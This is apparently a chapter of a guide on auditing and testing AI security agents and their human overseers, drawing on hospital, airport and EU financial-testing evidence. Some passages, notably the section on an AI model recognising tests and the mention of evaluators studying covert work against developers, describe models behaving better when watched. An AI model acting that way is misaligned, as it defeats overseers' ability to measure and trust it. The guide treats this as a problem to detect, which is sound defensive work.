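Suppose a company holds an audit every *T* days and each audit finds a given fault with probability *q*. A fault that arises at a random time waits *T*/2 days on average for the first audit. On average, 1/*q* − 1 audits miss it before one finds it, and each miss adds another *T* days. The average duration is therefore

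*T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1) = *T*(1/*q* − 1/2)

If an audit takes place every 90 days and always finds the fault, the fault lasts 45 days on average. If each audit has only a half chance of finding it, the average rises to 135 days. Running these weaker audits twice as often lowers the average to about 68 days, which is still worse than quarterly audits that always find the fault.

More frequent audits cost more, so there is a cheapest interval. Let *c* be the cost of an audit, λ the number of faults that arise per year, and *h* the yearly loss from one undetected fault. With *T* now in years and *q* = 1, the company pays *c*/*T* a year for audits and loses λ*hT*/2 a year to undetected faults. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

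−*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2 = 0, so *T* = √(2*c*/(λ*h*))

If an audit costs $20,000, two faults arise a year, and each fault costs the company $500,000 a year until someone finds it, the audit interval *T* is 0.2 years, or 73 days. The company then spends $100,000 a year on audits and loses $100,000 a year to faults.

The audit schedule does not have to match the optimum exactly. Quarterly audits would cost $205,000 a year in total, only 2.5 percent more than the optimum, while monthly audits would cost about $282,000 and a single yearly audit $520,000. Simple schedules also do well in structural engineering. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single components in which regular inspections, or inspections triggered by a fixed risk threshold, performed about as well as far more elaborately optimised plans. The comparison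 with AI agents is imperfect because a software update can break an agent overnight, whereas a steel joint wears gradually.

How reliably an audit finds faults matters more than how often it happens. If an audit finds each fault with probability *q*, the best interval between audits is √(*c*/(λ*h*(1/*q* − 1/2))). If the $20,000 audit finds each fault only half the time, the best interval falls to 42 days and the total cost rises to about $346,000 a year. An audit that found every fault would be worth buying at up to $60,000, three times the price of the less reliable one.

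These results depend on several assumptions:

- Faults arise at a steady rate, and each does harm at a steady rate. A fault that lets the agent wipe a database does all its harm at once, so the company needs to prevent it instead of auditing for it more often.
- Each audit has a fresh chance of finding the fault. If the auditors use the same method every time, they may miss the same fault every time. When half of all faults are invisible to the method, the average duration has no limit, whatever the interval.
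- The company repairs a fault as soon as an audit finds it. If repairs take 30 days, every fault lasts 30 days longer.
- Nothing else finds the fault first. Since monitoring and complaints from users will catch some, λ should count only the faults that they would miss.

Nobody knows λ or *h* precisely before the first audit. If *h* is $2 million, four times the estimate, the best interval is half as long. A company can revise its estimates after each audit, much as *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) recalculates the next inspection date from the current age of each component. Three new faults in the first two intervals would suggest a rate of about 7.5 a year instead of two, which would shorten the best interval to 38 days. That estimate is rough because three faults could be bad luck.

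### Audits after events, and permissions that expire

Many faults arise when something changes. If the vendor updates the agent ten days after an audit, a company on a 73-day schedule will wait 63 days to examine the new version. An audit triggered by the update could find a new fault the same week.

| Event | What to examine |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Results on past cases, and whether the agent and its checker now make the same mistakes |
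| Someone changes the envelope | Actual permissions, machine labels, and the total change since the first version |
| People repeatedly reverse one type of action | Every recent action of that type |
| An incident occurs | The full record, the override, the rollback and everyone who received the alarm |

Audits that follow each update have to be small. If the vendor updates the agent every week, a full $20,000 audit each time would cost over $1 million a year, whereas rerunning 400 past cases may cost very little.

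The number of reversed decisions that triggers an audit should depend on how often the agent acts. Suppose two wrongful isolations in a quarter trigger an audit, and the agent's normal error rate is 2 percent. With 30 server isolations a quarter, the company will hold an unnecessary audit in about 12 percent of quarters. With 270 laptop isolations, it will hold one in 97 percent of quarters.

Kang and colleagues want companies to report incidents to an official registry at 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. The 30-day report gives the auditor a natural deadline.

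Audits triggered by events may miss gradual changes, such as a limit that rises a little each quarter or attackers who slowly learn what the detector ignores. Brundage and colleagues therefore combine periodic examination of slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. They leave the fastest changes to continuous monitoring. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For example, "The agent isolates servers correctly" would become "version 4.2 isolates servers correctly while it can read the change calendar", and the finding would lapse with version 4.3.

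Permissions can lapse in a similar way. In the autonomy matrix described earlier, every row has an expiry date. If the accountable owner does not renew a row, a person must approve any action in it that the agent could previously take alone. The owner must base the renewal on the agent's recent record in that job. The interval can follow an existing company cycle, such as the annual policy review, but should be shorter for actions that could do widespread damage.

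An expiry date stops a forgotten permission from staying in force indefinitely, and the extra work created when it lapses will soon prompt someone to complain. But if the agent's permission on the file server lapses on a Saturday night, the agent will be waiting for approval when ransomware arrives on Sunday. Expiry dates should therefore fall on working days, with a reminder a few weeks ahead. Owners can also renew permissions without reviewing them, so an auditor should count the renewals that cite no evidence.

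### Checklists and tests of whether people can oversee

An auditor can assess human oversight with a checklist or an empirical test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. A checklist breaks the law into items to verify, such as whether overseers have had adequate training, know about their tendency to trust the system too much, and have a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

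The two can produce very different results. In September, OpenAI would have passed the item about a stop button, even though staff took two and a half hours to use it. The programmers in the coding study would have passed an item about knowing the system's limits because they had read a warning, but they left most of the silent defects in place.

Empirical tests take more work. Suppose five analysts each judge 20 wrongful isolations mixed with 20 correct ones, so that an analyst who reverses every decision does not get a perfect score. At ten minutes a case, that takes 33 hours of staff time. If the analysts catch 70 of the 100 wrongful isolations, their true catch rate is probably between 60 and 78 percent. The uncertainty is greater than this range suggests, because judgements by the same analyst tend to be similar.

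The result may also not carry over to daily work, where analysts have less time and do not expect a test. Tests of AI models have the same weakness. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the tested settings.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would help with an item like "adequate training", but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is misleading, as with OpenAI's stop button. It seems better to base the choice on the stakes. If the agent is allowed to isolate servers only because people can reverse its mistakes, the auditor should test whether they can, even if every item on the checklist is ticked. A checklist is enough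 for simpler matters, such as whether the on-call list is up to date.

System updates and staff changes are possible occasions to repeat the tests, and staff turnover gives a rough guide to how often. If a third of the analysts leave each year, fewer than half of the current team were there for a test run two years ago.

Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. An agreed pass mark, such as catching 80 percent of wrongful isolations within 15 minutes, makes that argument harder to defend.

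### The auditor's independence

In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it also audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) use this case to argue that AI assessors should not depend financially on the companies they assess. They add that assessors may own shares in those companies or hope to work for them later.

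Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, and avoid selling other services to the companies they audit. Lead auditors would hold no direct stake in the company. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence. By the 10 percent standard, a firm that charges one client $80,000 a year for four audits would need at least $800,000 in total annual fees. A small specialist firm may well earn less. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors of the most advanced AI may need a higher limit, because its developers are only a small part of the AI industry.

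A company can have one of its own employees do routine audits, provided that person does not report to the head of security. The vendor and the managed-service provider are poor choices because the audit may find them at fault.

Auditors' independence also depends on what they can access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

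OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company has fallen short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees it may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but researchers make similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

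Apollo's terms with OpenAI, described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, might be a workable compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing. These terms do not solve the problem of the company choosing who is interviewed, because an assessor cannot report a gap that nobody has mentioned.

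### The White House deadlines

A company that audits its own security agent usually cannot examine the AI model inside it, so it must rely on whoever audits the model's developer. On 29 September 2026, six developers and suppliers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A signatory monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the signatory fixes any problems.

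The accord had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
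| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The White House has published little about the content of the standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a statement that the controls should monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but the statement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, a sample size or a time limit for stopping a model.

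The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord also has no formal enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

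The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to adopt the standards the auditors will presumably apply. An early start could be useful if the auditors spend January learning how the controls work. But if they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own work. A company could also meet all five commitments by the end of January before an auditor has tested any controls.

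## Unannounced exercises

Serious attacks are rare, so even a thorough audit may find few records of how a team handles one. An unannounced exercise provides more evidence by simulating an attack or failure without warning the participants.

An announced drill shows what a team can do when it has time to prepare, while an unannounced one on an ordinary night comes closer to showing what the team usually does. A team that fails the announced drill lacks skill, tools or access. If it passes that drill but fails the unannounced one, it probably has all three, and the company should look at workload, staffing and habits instead.

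### Hospitals during inspection weeks

American hospitals provide some of the best evidence that people work differently when they know someone is checking. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, inspects each one without notice every 18 to 36 months. AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, says an inspection takes a week and staff know when one is under way. Since hospitals can't choose the week, patients admitted during it should be much like those admitted just before or after.

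*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared deaths among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, admitted during inspection weeks with deaths among those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. It covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks and about 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

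Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is one fewer death per 830 admissions, or about 290 fewer in the whole sample, with an interval of about 24 to 540. The adjusted gap was larger at major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74).

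Both intervals come close to zero. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but the cause is unclear. Infections, deaths after cardiac arrest and other safety measures showed no significant change. In *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Miller reports that the effect did not seem tied to anything the inspectors focus on, and that general vigilance may explain it. Hospitals might also have had more senior doctors on the wards that week.

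The inspections were unannounced, but staff provided most of the care after they knew about them. The study therefore measures the effect of being watched, which disappeared when the inspectors left. In a security exercise, a team may also perform better than usual once it recognises the test. The observer should ask all participants when they first suspected a test, and score their actions before then separately.

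### When the chance of a test changes behaviour

Surprise tests may also discourage people from cutting corners. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Suppose an analyst can skip a required check and gain *g* in saved time and effort. With probability *p* the case is a test, and failing it brings a penalty *F*. Following the procedure is then the better choice when

*pF* > *g*

If checking an alert takes five minutes and failing a test means eight hours of retraining, checking saves an analyst time on average only if *p*, the share of alerts that are tests, exceeds 5/480, or one in 96. An analyst who opens 48 alerts a shift would need to get a test about every two shifts.

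Four exercises a year fall far short of this. The analyst opens about 10,560 alerts over 220 shifts, so even if all four exercises fall on this analyst, only one alert in 2,640 is a test, and the penalty would have to exceed 220 hours of retraining. Full exercises are useful for finding weaknesses but too rare to deter everyday shortcuts. Test cases hidden in the daily work, covered in the next section, can be far more frequent.

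If a test costs *c* and catching a skipped check saves *L*, testing is worthwhile for managers only when staff skip more than a share *c*/*L* of their checks. When everyone follows the procedure, the tests find nothing and managers are tempted to cut them, after which staff start skipping checks again. If both sides keep adjusting, the share of skipped checks settles around *c*/*L*. A heavier penalty doesn't change that share, because managers respond by testing less. To keep staff from skipping checks, the company has to commit to a testing rate slightly above *g*/*F* and maintain it even when the tests find nothing.

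All of this assumes that people decide to skip the check. An honest analyst who overlooks a warning ten hours into a night shift didn't choose to miss it. A bigger penalty won't help them notice the warning, and it may give them a reason to hide the mistake.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, has tried to separate these cases. When a screener fails a covert test, the testers record whether the screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or gave the step too little importance. Only the last cause resembles the inspection game. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that testers struggled to tell the causes apart. For most of the failures GAO observed in tests run by headquarters staff, testers recorded the same cause, which they said they chose by default after ruling out the other two. A company should therefore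 be careful before concluding that a failed exercise shows a lack of effort.

### Choosing the day

The simplest random schedule gives every day the same chance of an exercise. At an average of four a year, the daily chance is 4/365, and the chance of no exercise in a given 90 days is

(1 − 4/365)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.37

The team has a 37 percent chance of going a whole quarter without an exercise, and a 2 percent chance of going a whole year. But staff can never rule out an exercise today, because having one yesterday doesn't make another any less likely.

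Picking one random day in each quarter guarantees four exercises a year, never much more than six months apart. But once the exercise has taken place, staff know they can relax until the next quarter, which on average leaves half the quarter predictable. If no exercise has taken place yet, the end of the quarter becomes predictable too. With ten days left, the chance of an exercise that day is one in ten, and it rises daily until the exercise is certain on the last day.

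A company can combine guaranteed and chance exercises by holding one on a random day each quarter and adding a 1 in 180 chance of an extra exercise each day. This averages about six exercises a year. A team that had its guaranteed exercise in the middle of a quarter would still have a 22 percent chance of another before the quarter ended.

A computer should pick the hour of each exercise at random, since people who pick "random" times tend to avoid 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Office hours make up only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so roughly three in four exercises should fall at night or on a weekend. The person in charge may reject an unsafe time, such as the night of a payroll migration, but should record the reason and draw again. An auditor can then check whether the rejected times keep falling on the same shift.

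### Covert tests at American airports

American airports have tested their screeners covertly for years, with results that are mostly classified. The best-known figure comes from a leak reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In 2015, undercover teams from the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95 percent of attempts. *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (WTVR, 2015) gives the count as 67 of 70.

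The tests took place at eight airports, according to *TSA*, the inspector general's testimony to Congress (Roth, 2015), although the press reported dozens. Based on 70 attempts, the checkpoints' true detection rate under these conditions was probably between 1 and 12 percent. That rate is for the whole checkpoint, since Roth described failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. The testers were auditors without special training, so skilled attackers might have done at least as well.

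Results in the next round were also poor. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who put the failure rate at more than half and "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether the two rounds were equally hard, so the figure doesn't show that screening had improved.

TSA's own tests had produced better results, partly because local staff ran them. An earlier GAO report, *Aviation Security* (2016), describes how TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA concluded that its own results had probably overstated their performance. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. Zenko adds in *How Not to Red Team* that testers who feel close to the staff may want them to succeed,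 or even tip them off.

TSA then had teams from headquarters repeat some of the local tests. GAO's 2019 report compared the results from about 15,600 tests. In each of three half-year periods, screeners at checkpoints caught fewer items when headquarters ran the test, and the gap was larger than TSA's limit. The gap for checked baggage stayed within the limit, perhaps because the staff who screen it rarely see who brought it in.

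GAO also saw how screeners could recognise a test. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised tests because the testers used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many run by headquarters.

A separate TSA office, Inspection, took more care. Its testers had detailed cover stories, and the local security director learned of the test only just before it began. The office tested several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly. A security operations centre can copy most of this. It should use a new server name, account and program for each exercise, test every site at once, and not repeat the exercise the next day.

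TSA eventually judged both the local and the headquarters results too unreliable for national analysis. According to GAO, TSA introduced a new method called Index Testing in March 2020.

### Findings that nobody acted on

Even a well-run test is of little use if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds. In 2016, GAO found that TSA headquarters neither required airports to act on recommendations from covert tests nor tracked whether they did. TSA had set up a process in 2015 to deal with weaknesses that affected the whole system. TSA Inspection submitted nine, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them. It sometimes took up to seven months to assign an office to start work on a weakness.

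The same thing seems to have happened again, for a new reason. In July 2025 the department began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reports that the inspector general's undercover teams then found that the scanners could not screen shoes effectively. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them the TSA leaders who would have to fix the problem.

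The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025. Federal rules gave the department 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Then-secretary Kristi Noem told lawmakers that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this. On 3 April, Senator Tammy Duckworth told TSA in a letter that it had still taken no corrective action, and demanded an end to the policy.

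Secrecy before a test keeps it realistic, and some secrecy afterwards keeps attackers from learning about the weakness, but whoever has to repair the weakness must be able to read the finding. Zenko argues that running a test and ignoring it can be far worse than not testing at all. That may be too strong, since an ignored finding can still be useful to a later manager, but after a test the company can no longer claim that nobody knew. Findings need a named owner and a deadline, as audit findings do. A company could allow five working days to choose the owner.

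### The EU's tests of financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires large banks, clearing houses and other important financial firms to undergo covert threat-led penetration tests, in which hired attackers imitate real criminals or spies. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test. The only others who may know about it are the firm's management body, the testers, a company that researches likely threats, and the supervising authority. Those who know use a code name for it where possible. The defenders, called the blue team, are not told. According to the regulation's preamble, this is because staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would alter the result.

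The control team picks at least three attack scenarios. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and runs against the live systems that support the firm's critical functions. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the rest of the defence. If staff detect the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret and keeps the response from escalating too far.

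The leader of the control team may suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or assets or to disrupt critical services. As a last resort, and only with the authority's approval, the test may continue as an open exercise in which attackers and defenders work together. Testers must carry insurance and use tools that can reach only specified systems and that stop working at a set time. At the end, the testers remove any backdoors and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

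The firm then tells the blue team what happened, and several deadlines follow:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The testers report on the attack | 4 weeks after it ends |
| The blue team reports, and both sides replay the attack together | 10 weeks after it ends |
| The firm submits a summary and a repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

For every weakness, the repair plan must give the root cause, the staff responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. If TSA had followed a rule like this, it probably would not have taken seven months to decide which office was responsible.

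The Act requires a test at least every three years, although the authority can ask for more or fewer. This interval is a weakness for a team that relies on AI, because by the next test the agent will probably have changed many times and many of the analysts who took part in the last one may have left. Firms other than the most significant banks may also use their own employees as testers and have to bring in outsiders only for every third test, which means once every nine years if they test every three. A company could keep the three-year test for its whole defence and run much smaller exercises in between.

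### An exercise for an AI-run operations centre

Suppose an AI agent sorts alerts and isolates machines at night while one analyst supervises it. An override drill has already shown that the analyst can reconnect a server. An unannounced exercise tests whether the analyst can tell correct isolations from mistaken ones, and whether an attacker can talk the analyst into overriding the agent.

The testers prepare two spare file servers with ordinary names, dummy files and several weeks of simulated daily use. At a randomly chosen hour, they start:

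| Minute | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A harmless program on the first server renames files and deletes backups, as ransomware would | The agent isolates the server within seconds. The analyst opens the alert within 15 minutes and leaves the server isolated |
| 20 | A tester phones, posing as the administrator, and asks the analyst to reconnect the server | The analyst finds nothing in the change calendar, calls the administrator back on the number in the staff directory, and refuses |
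| 60 | A similar program runs on the second server, this time with an approved entry in the change calendar | The agent leaves the server alone. If it isolates the server, the analyst reconnects it within 15 minutes |

An analyst who reconnects every server will fail the exercise at minute 20, and one who never reconnects any will fail at minute 60 if the agent makes a mistake then. The phone call matters because an attacker can also exploit the analyst's right to override the agent, and may find it easier to deceive the analyst than to evade the detector.

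The EU runs its tests on live systems, which is more realistic. For an agent that acts within seconds, spare servers are safer, because it could disrupt a real service before anyone had time to stop the exercise. Other safeguards limit what can go wrong:

- The control team consists of the accountable owner, an exercise leader from outside the security team, and a manager at the managed-service provider.
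- The test program runs only on the two listed servers and stops by itself after 90 minutes.
- No real service depends on either server, and the agent's usual limits stay in force.
- The leader watches throughout and stops the exercise if the agent acts on any other machine, or if staff are about to contact customers, regulators or the police.
- A second analyst is on standby for the ordinary alerts. At ten minutes each, about nine would otherwise go unopened in 90 minutes.
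- Afterwards, the testers remove every program and account they added, and the leader checks them off against a list made beforehand.

Unannounced tests of weapons detection need stricter limits. At Kenwood, a warning reached the police by phone after officials had cancelled it. An alert from a surprise test with a replica gun at a school could reach them the same way, so it is better to show reviewers recorded images and ensure that nobody else receives the alert.

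As with an override drill, a record of where each response slowed down or went wrong is more useful than a single pass or fail result.

### When a real attack arrives during the test

If a company runs six exercises a year and suffers two real intrusions that look just as serious, three in four of these alerts are tests. An analyst who guesses that an alert is a test will usually be right, but the guess is still dangerous, so staff have to treat every alert as real until the control team tells them otherwise. If they ask whether an alert is a test, the control team should always tell them to handle it as real, because any other answer would soon give the tests away.

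The exercise leader keeps a list of the exact programs, accounts, machines and times used in the exercise. When staff escalate an alert, the leader compares it with the list. If everything matches, the exercise continues. A match on the machine's name alone isn't enough, because a real intruder might have got into the same machine.

If anything does not match, or the leader can't settle the question within five minutes, the exercise ends. The leader stops the test program, tells the shift lead which alerts came from it, and hands over the list so that nobody investigates the testers by mistake. The spare server stays isolated until someone has checked it. Ending an exercise unnecessarily means repeating it another night, which is less harmful than giving an intruder an extra half-hour.

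### Fairness to staff

Staff should know that surprise exercises take place, what kinds of deception the testers may use and what happens after a failure. Only the timing and the scenario need to be secret. The EU's rules require the test plan to set ethical boundaries for deceiving staff, and a company should do the same. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent employees a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and it later apologised. A tester can pose as an administrator without exploiting anyone's hopes about pay or fears about their family.

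A single failed test is also weak evidence that an analyst performs poorly. If 20 analysts each respond correctly 90 percent of the time and take one test each, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will fail. American law requires airport screeners who fail a covert test to take remedial training before they return to screening. Retraining makes sense when someone lacks a skill, but it can't be the main remedy when 67 of 70 covert attempts to get past screeners succeed. Discipline should depend on a pattern of deliberate shortcuts or on misconduct such as sharing the exercise schedule, not on a single failed test.

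Tests can also harm performance by making people anxious. After screeners complained of this, TSA added practice runs to its annual proficiency tests, which are announced, and spread the parts over the year. According to TSA officials, pass rates then rose, possibly because the old tests had understated the screeners' ability or because the new ones were easier. For a surprise exercise, a conversation at the end of the shift probably helps more than a practice run. The analyst learns which events were real and can explain decisions that look strange in the log. Anyone woken at night for an exercise should get equivalent time off.

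### When the AI model recognises the test

AI models can also recognise tests. A spare server may have files that nobody opens, accounts that log in at suspiciously regular times, or a program that appeared in an earlier exercise. An agent that responds to such clues may act more carefully in the exercise than on the real network, much as the screeners did when they saw the familiar bag. Training on past exercises could be enough to teach it to treat a certain kind of server differently, even if it has no intention to deceive, so the company should keep exercises out of the training data.

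More realistic exercises help, but nobody can be sure of removing every clue that they are exercises. The company therefore also has to examine a sample of the agent's live decisions. If the auditor draws the sample after the agent has acted, nothing at the time of a decision shows the agent that someone will check it.

Comparing test results with live results can show whether the agent performs worse in real work. Suppose it makes the wrong decision in 2 percent of test cases and 6 percent of similar live ones. The company would need about 375 cases of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that size. A gap doesn't prove that the agent recognises tests, because the test cases may be easier. To find out, the testers can make the same cases look more like normal work. If the agent's error rate then rises, recognition becomes the more likely explanation.

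Reviewing live decisions can't replace exercises, because a random sample of them will contain very few real attacks. To test responses to attacks, testers can rebuild past incidents from the company's own records. A rebuilt incident gives the agent fewer clues that the situation is artificial than an invented scenario does.

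## Known test cases hidden in the daily work

A company can measure how often an analyst overlooks the agent's ordinary mistakes by hiding seeded cases, which are items with known right answers, in the analyst's real work. The share that the analyst gets right is the catch rate. A few unannounced exercises a year can't provide this measurement, but they do show how a team handles a whole attack.

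Suppose the company wants to know whether analysts notice when the agent isolates a healthy server. The method has five steps:

1. Someone outside the analysts' team builds the case. They invent an alert in which the agent isolates a server for running a harmless backup program, and create the records that would show an analyst the mistake.
2. Software adds the case to the analyst's queue at a random time, in the same format as the other alerts.
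3. The software records when the analyst opens the case, what evidence they look at and what they decide.
4. After the decision, the screen reveals that the case was a test and shows the right answer.
5. The software removes the case before it can set off a real response. If the analyst orders the server's reconnection, the software holds the command. If the analyst leaves the server isolated, the software closes the case so that the next shift doesn't pick it up.

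### Fictional weapons on airport X-rays

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way, using threat image projection. The system stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. During normal screening, it merges one into the image of a passenger's bag, matching the colour and brightness to whatever overlaps it. If the screener reports the weapon, the system immediately displays a message that it was fictional. The airport calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional weapons they report. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before they go back to work.

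The test only works if the images look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 images from its machines. The screeners found about 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the image was fine but the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of the images showing loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those showing a bag or suitcase.

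The airport's hit rate was 88 percent. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would find, because unrealistic images are easier to spot. The effect may be modest. Of every 100 images, 34 were unrealistic, and even if the screeners caught all of those, they also caught 54 of the other 66, or 82 percent. But projected images test only whether a screener recognises a weapon on the screen. The American covert tests of 2015 covered the whole checkpoint, and 67 of 70 attempts got through.

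Seeded cases may also help people find real threats, since people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in only one display out of ten. Each student also did a version with 50 extra displays, each followed by the right answer. For about half the students, the extra displays were scattered among the ordinary ones and all contained a T. For the rest, they came in a single block and only half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68 to 76 percent.

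However, when students had to look for both a T and an O, and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew the students' gaze towards shapes like that letter but didn't make them search more of the display. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing security alerts, but the result suggests that a team should vary its test cases. If it uses only ransomware cases, its analysts may get no better at noticing a stolen account.

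### Samples for medical laboratories

American laboratories that test patients' samples also have to process cases with known answers. The rules are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, and the agency that enforces them explains them in CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024). They differ from airport practice in several ways:

| | Airport screening | Medical laboratories |
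|---|---|---|
| Does the person know it is a test? | No, unless the image looks wrong | Yes, the samples arrive in a kit with instructions |
| Whose score counts? | The screener's | The laboratory's |
| When does it happen? | During normal shifts | Usually three times a year, with five samples per test |
| What follows a low score? | Under EU rules, retraining and an image test | The laboratory must find and correct the cause. Repeated failure can cost it the right to run that test |

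Because the laboratory knows which samples are tests, the rules are meant to stop it from giving them special care. The usual staff must test them alongside patients' samples, by the usual method and as many times as they would test a patient's sample. The person who does the work and the laboratory's director both sign a statement confirming this. Staff may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends its test samples to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate for at least a year.

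Five samples are also too few to judge a laboratory. In bacteriology, for example, the pass mark is 80 percent, so a laboratory that has to identify five samples may get one wrong. A laboratory that identifies 90 percent of samples correctly will pass 92 percent of rounds, but a laboratory that identifies only 70 percent correctly will still pass 53 percent. The rules partly make up for this by treating two failures in three rounds as more serious. That would catch the worse laboratory in about 46 percent of years and the better one in about 2 percent.

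People seem to perform better when they know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories received some test samples openly and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories reported more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

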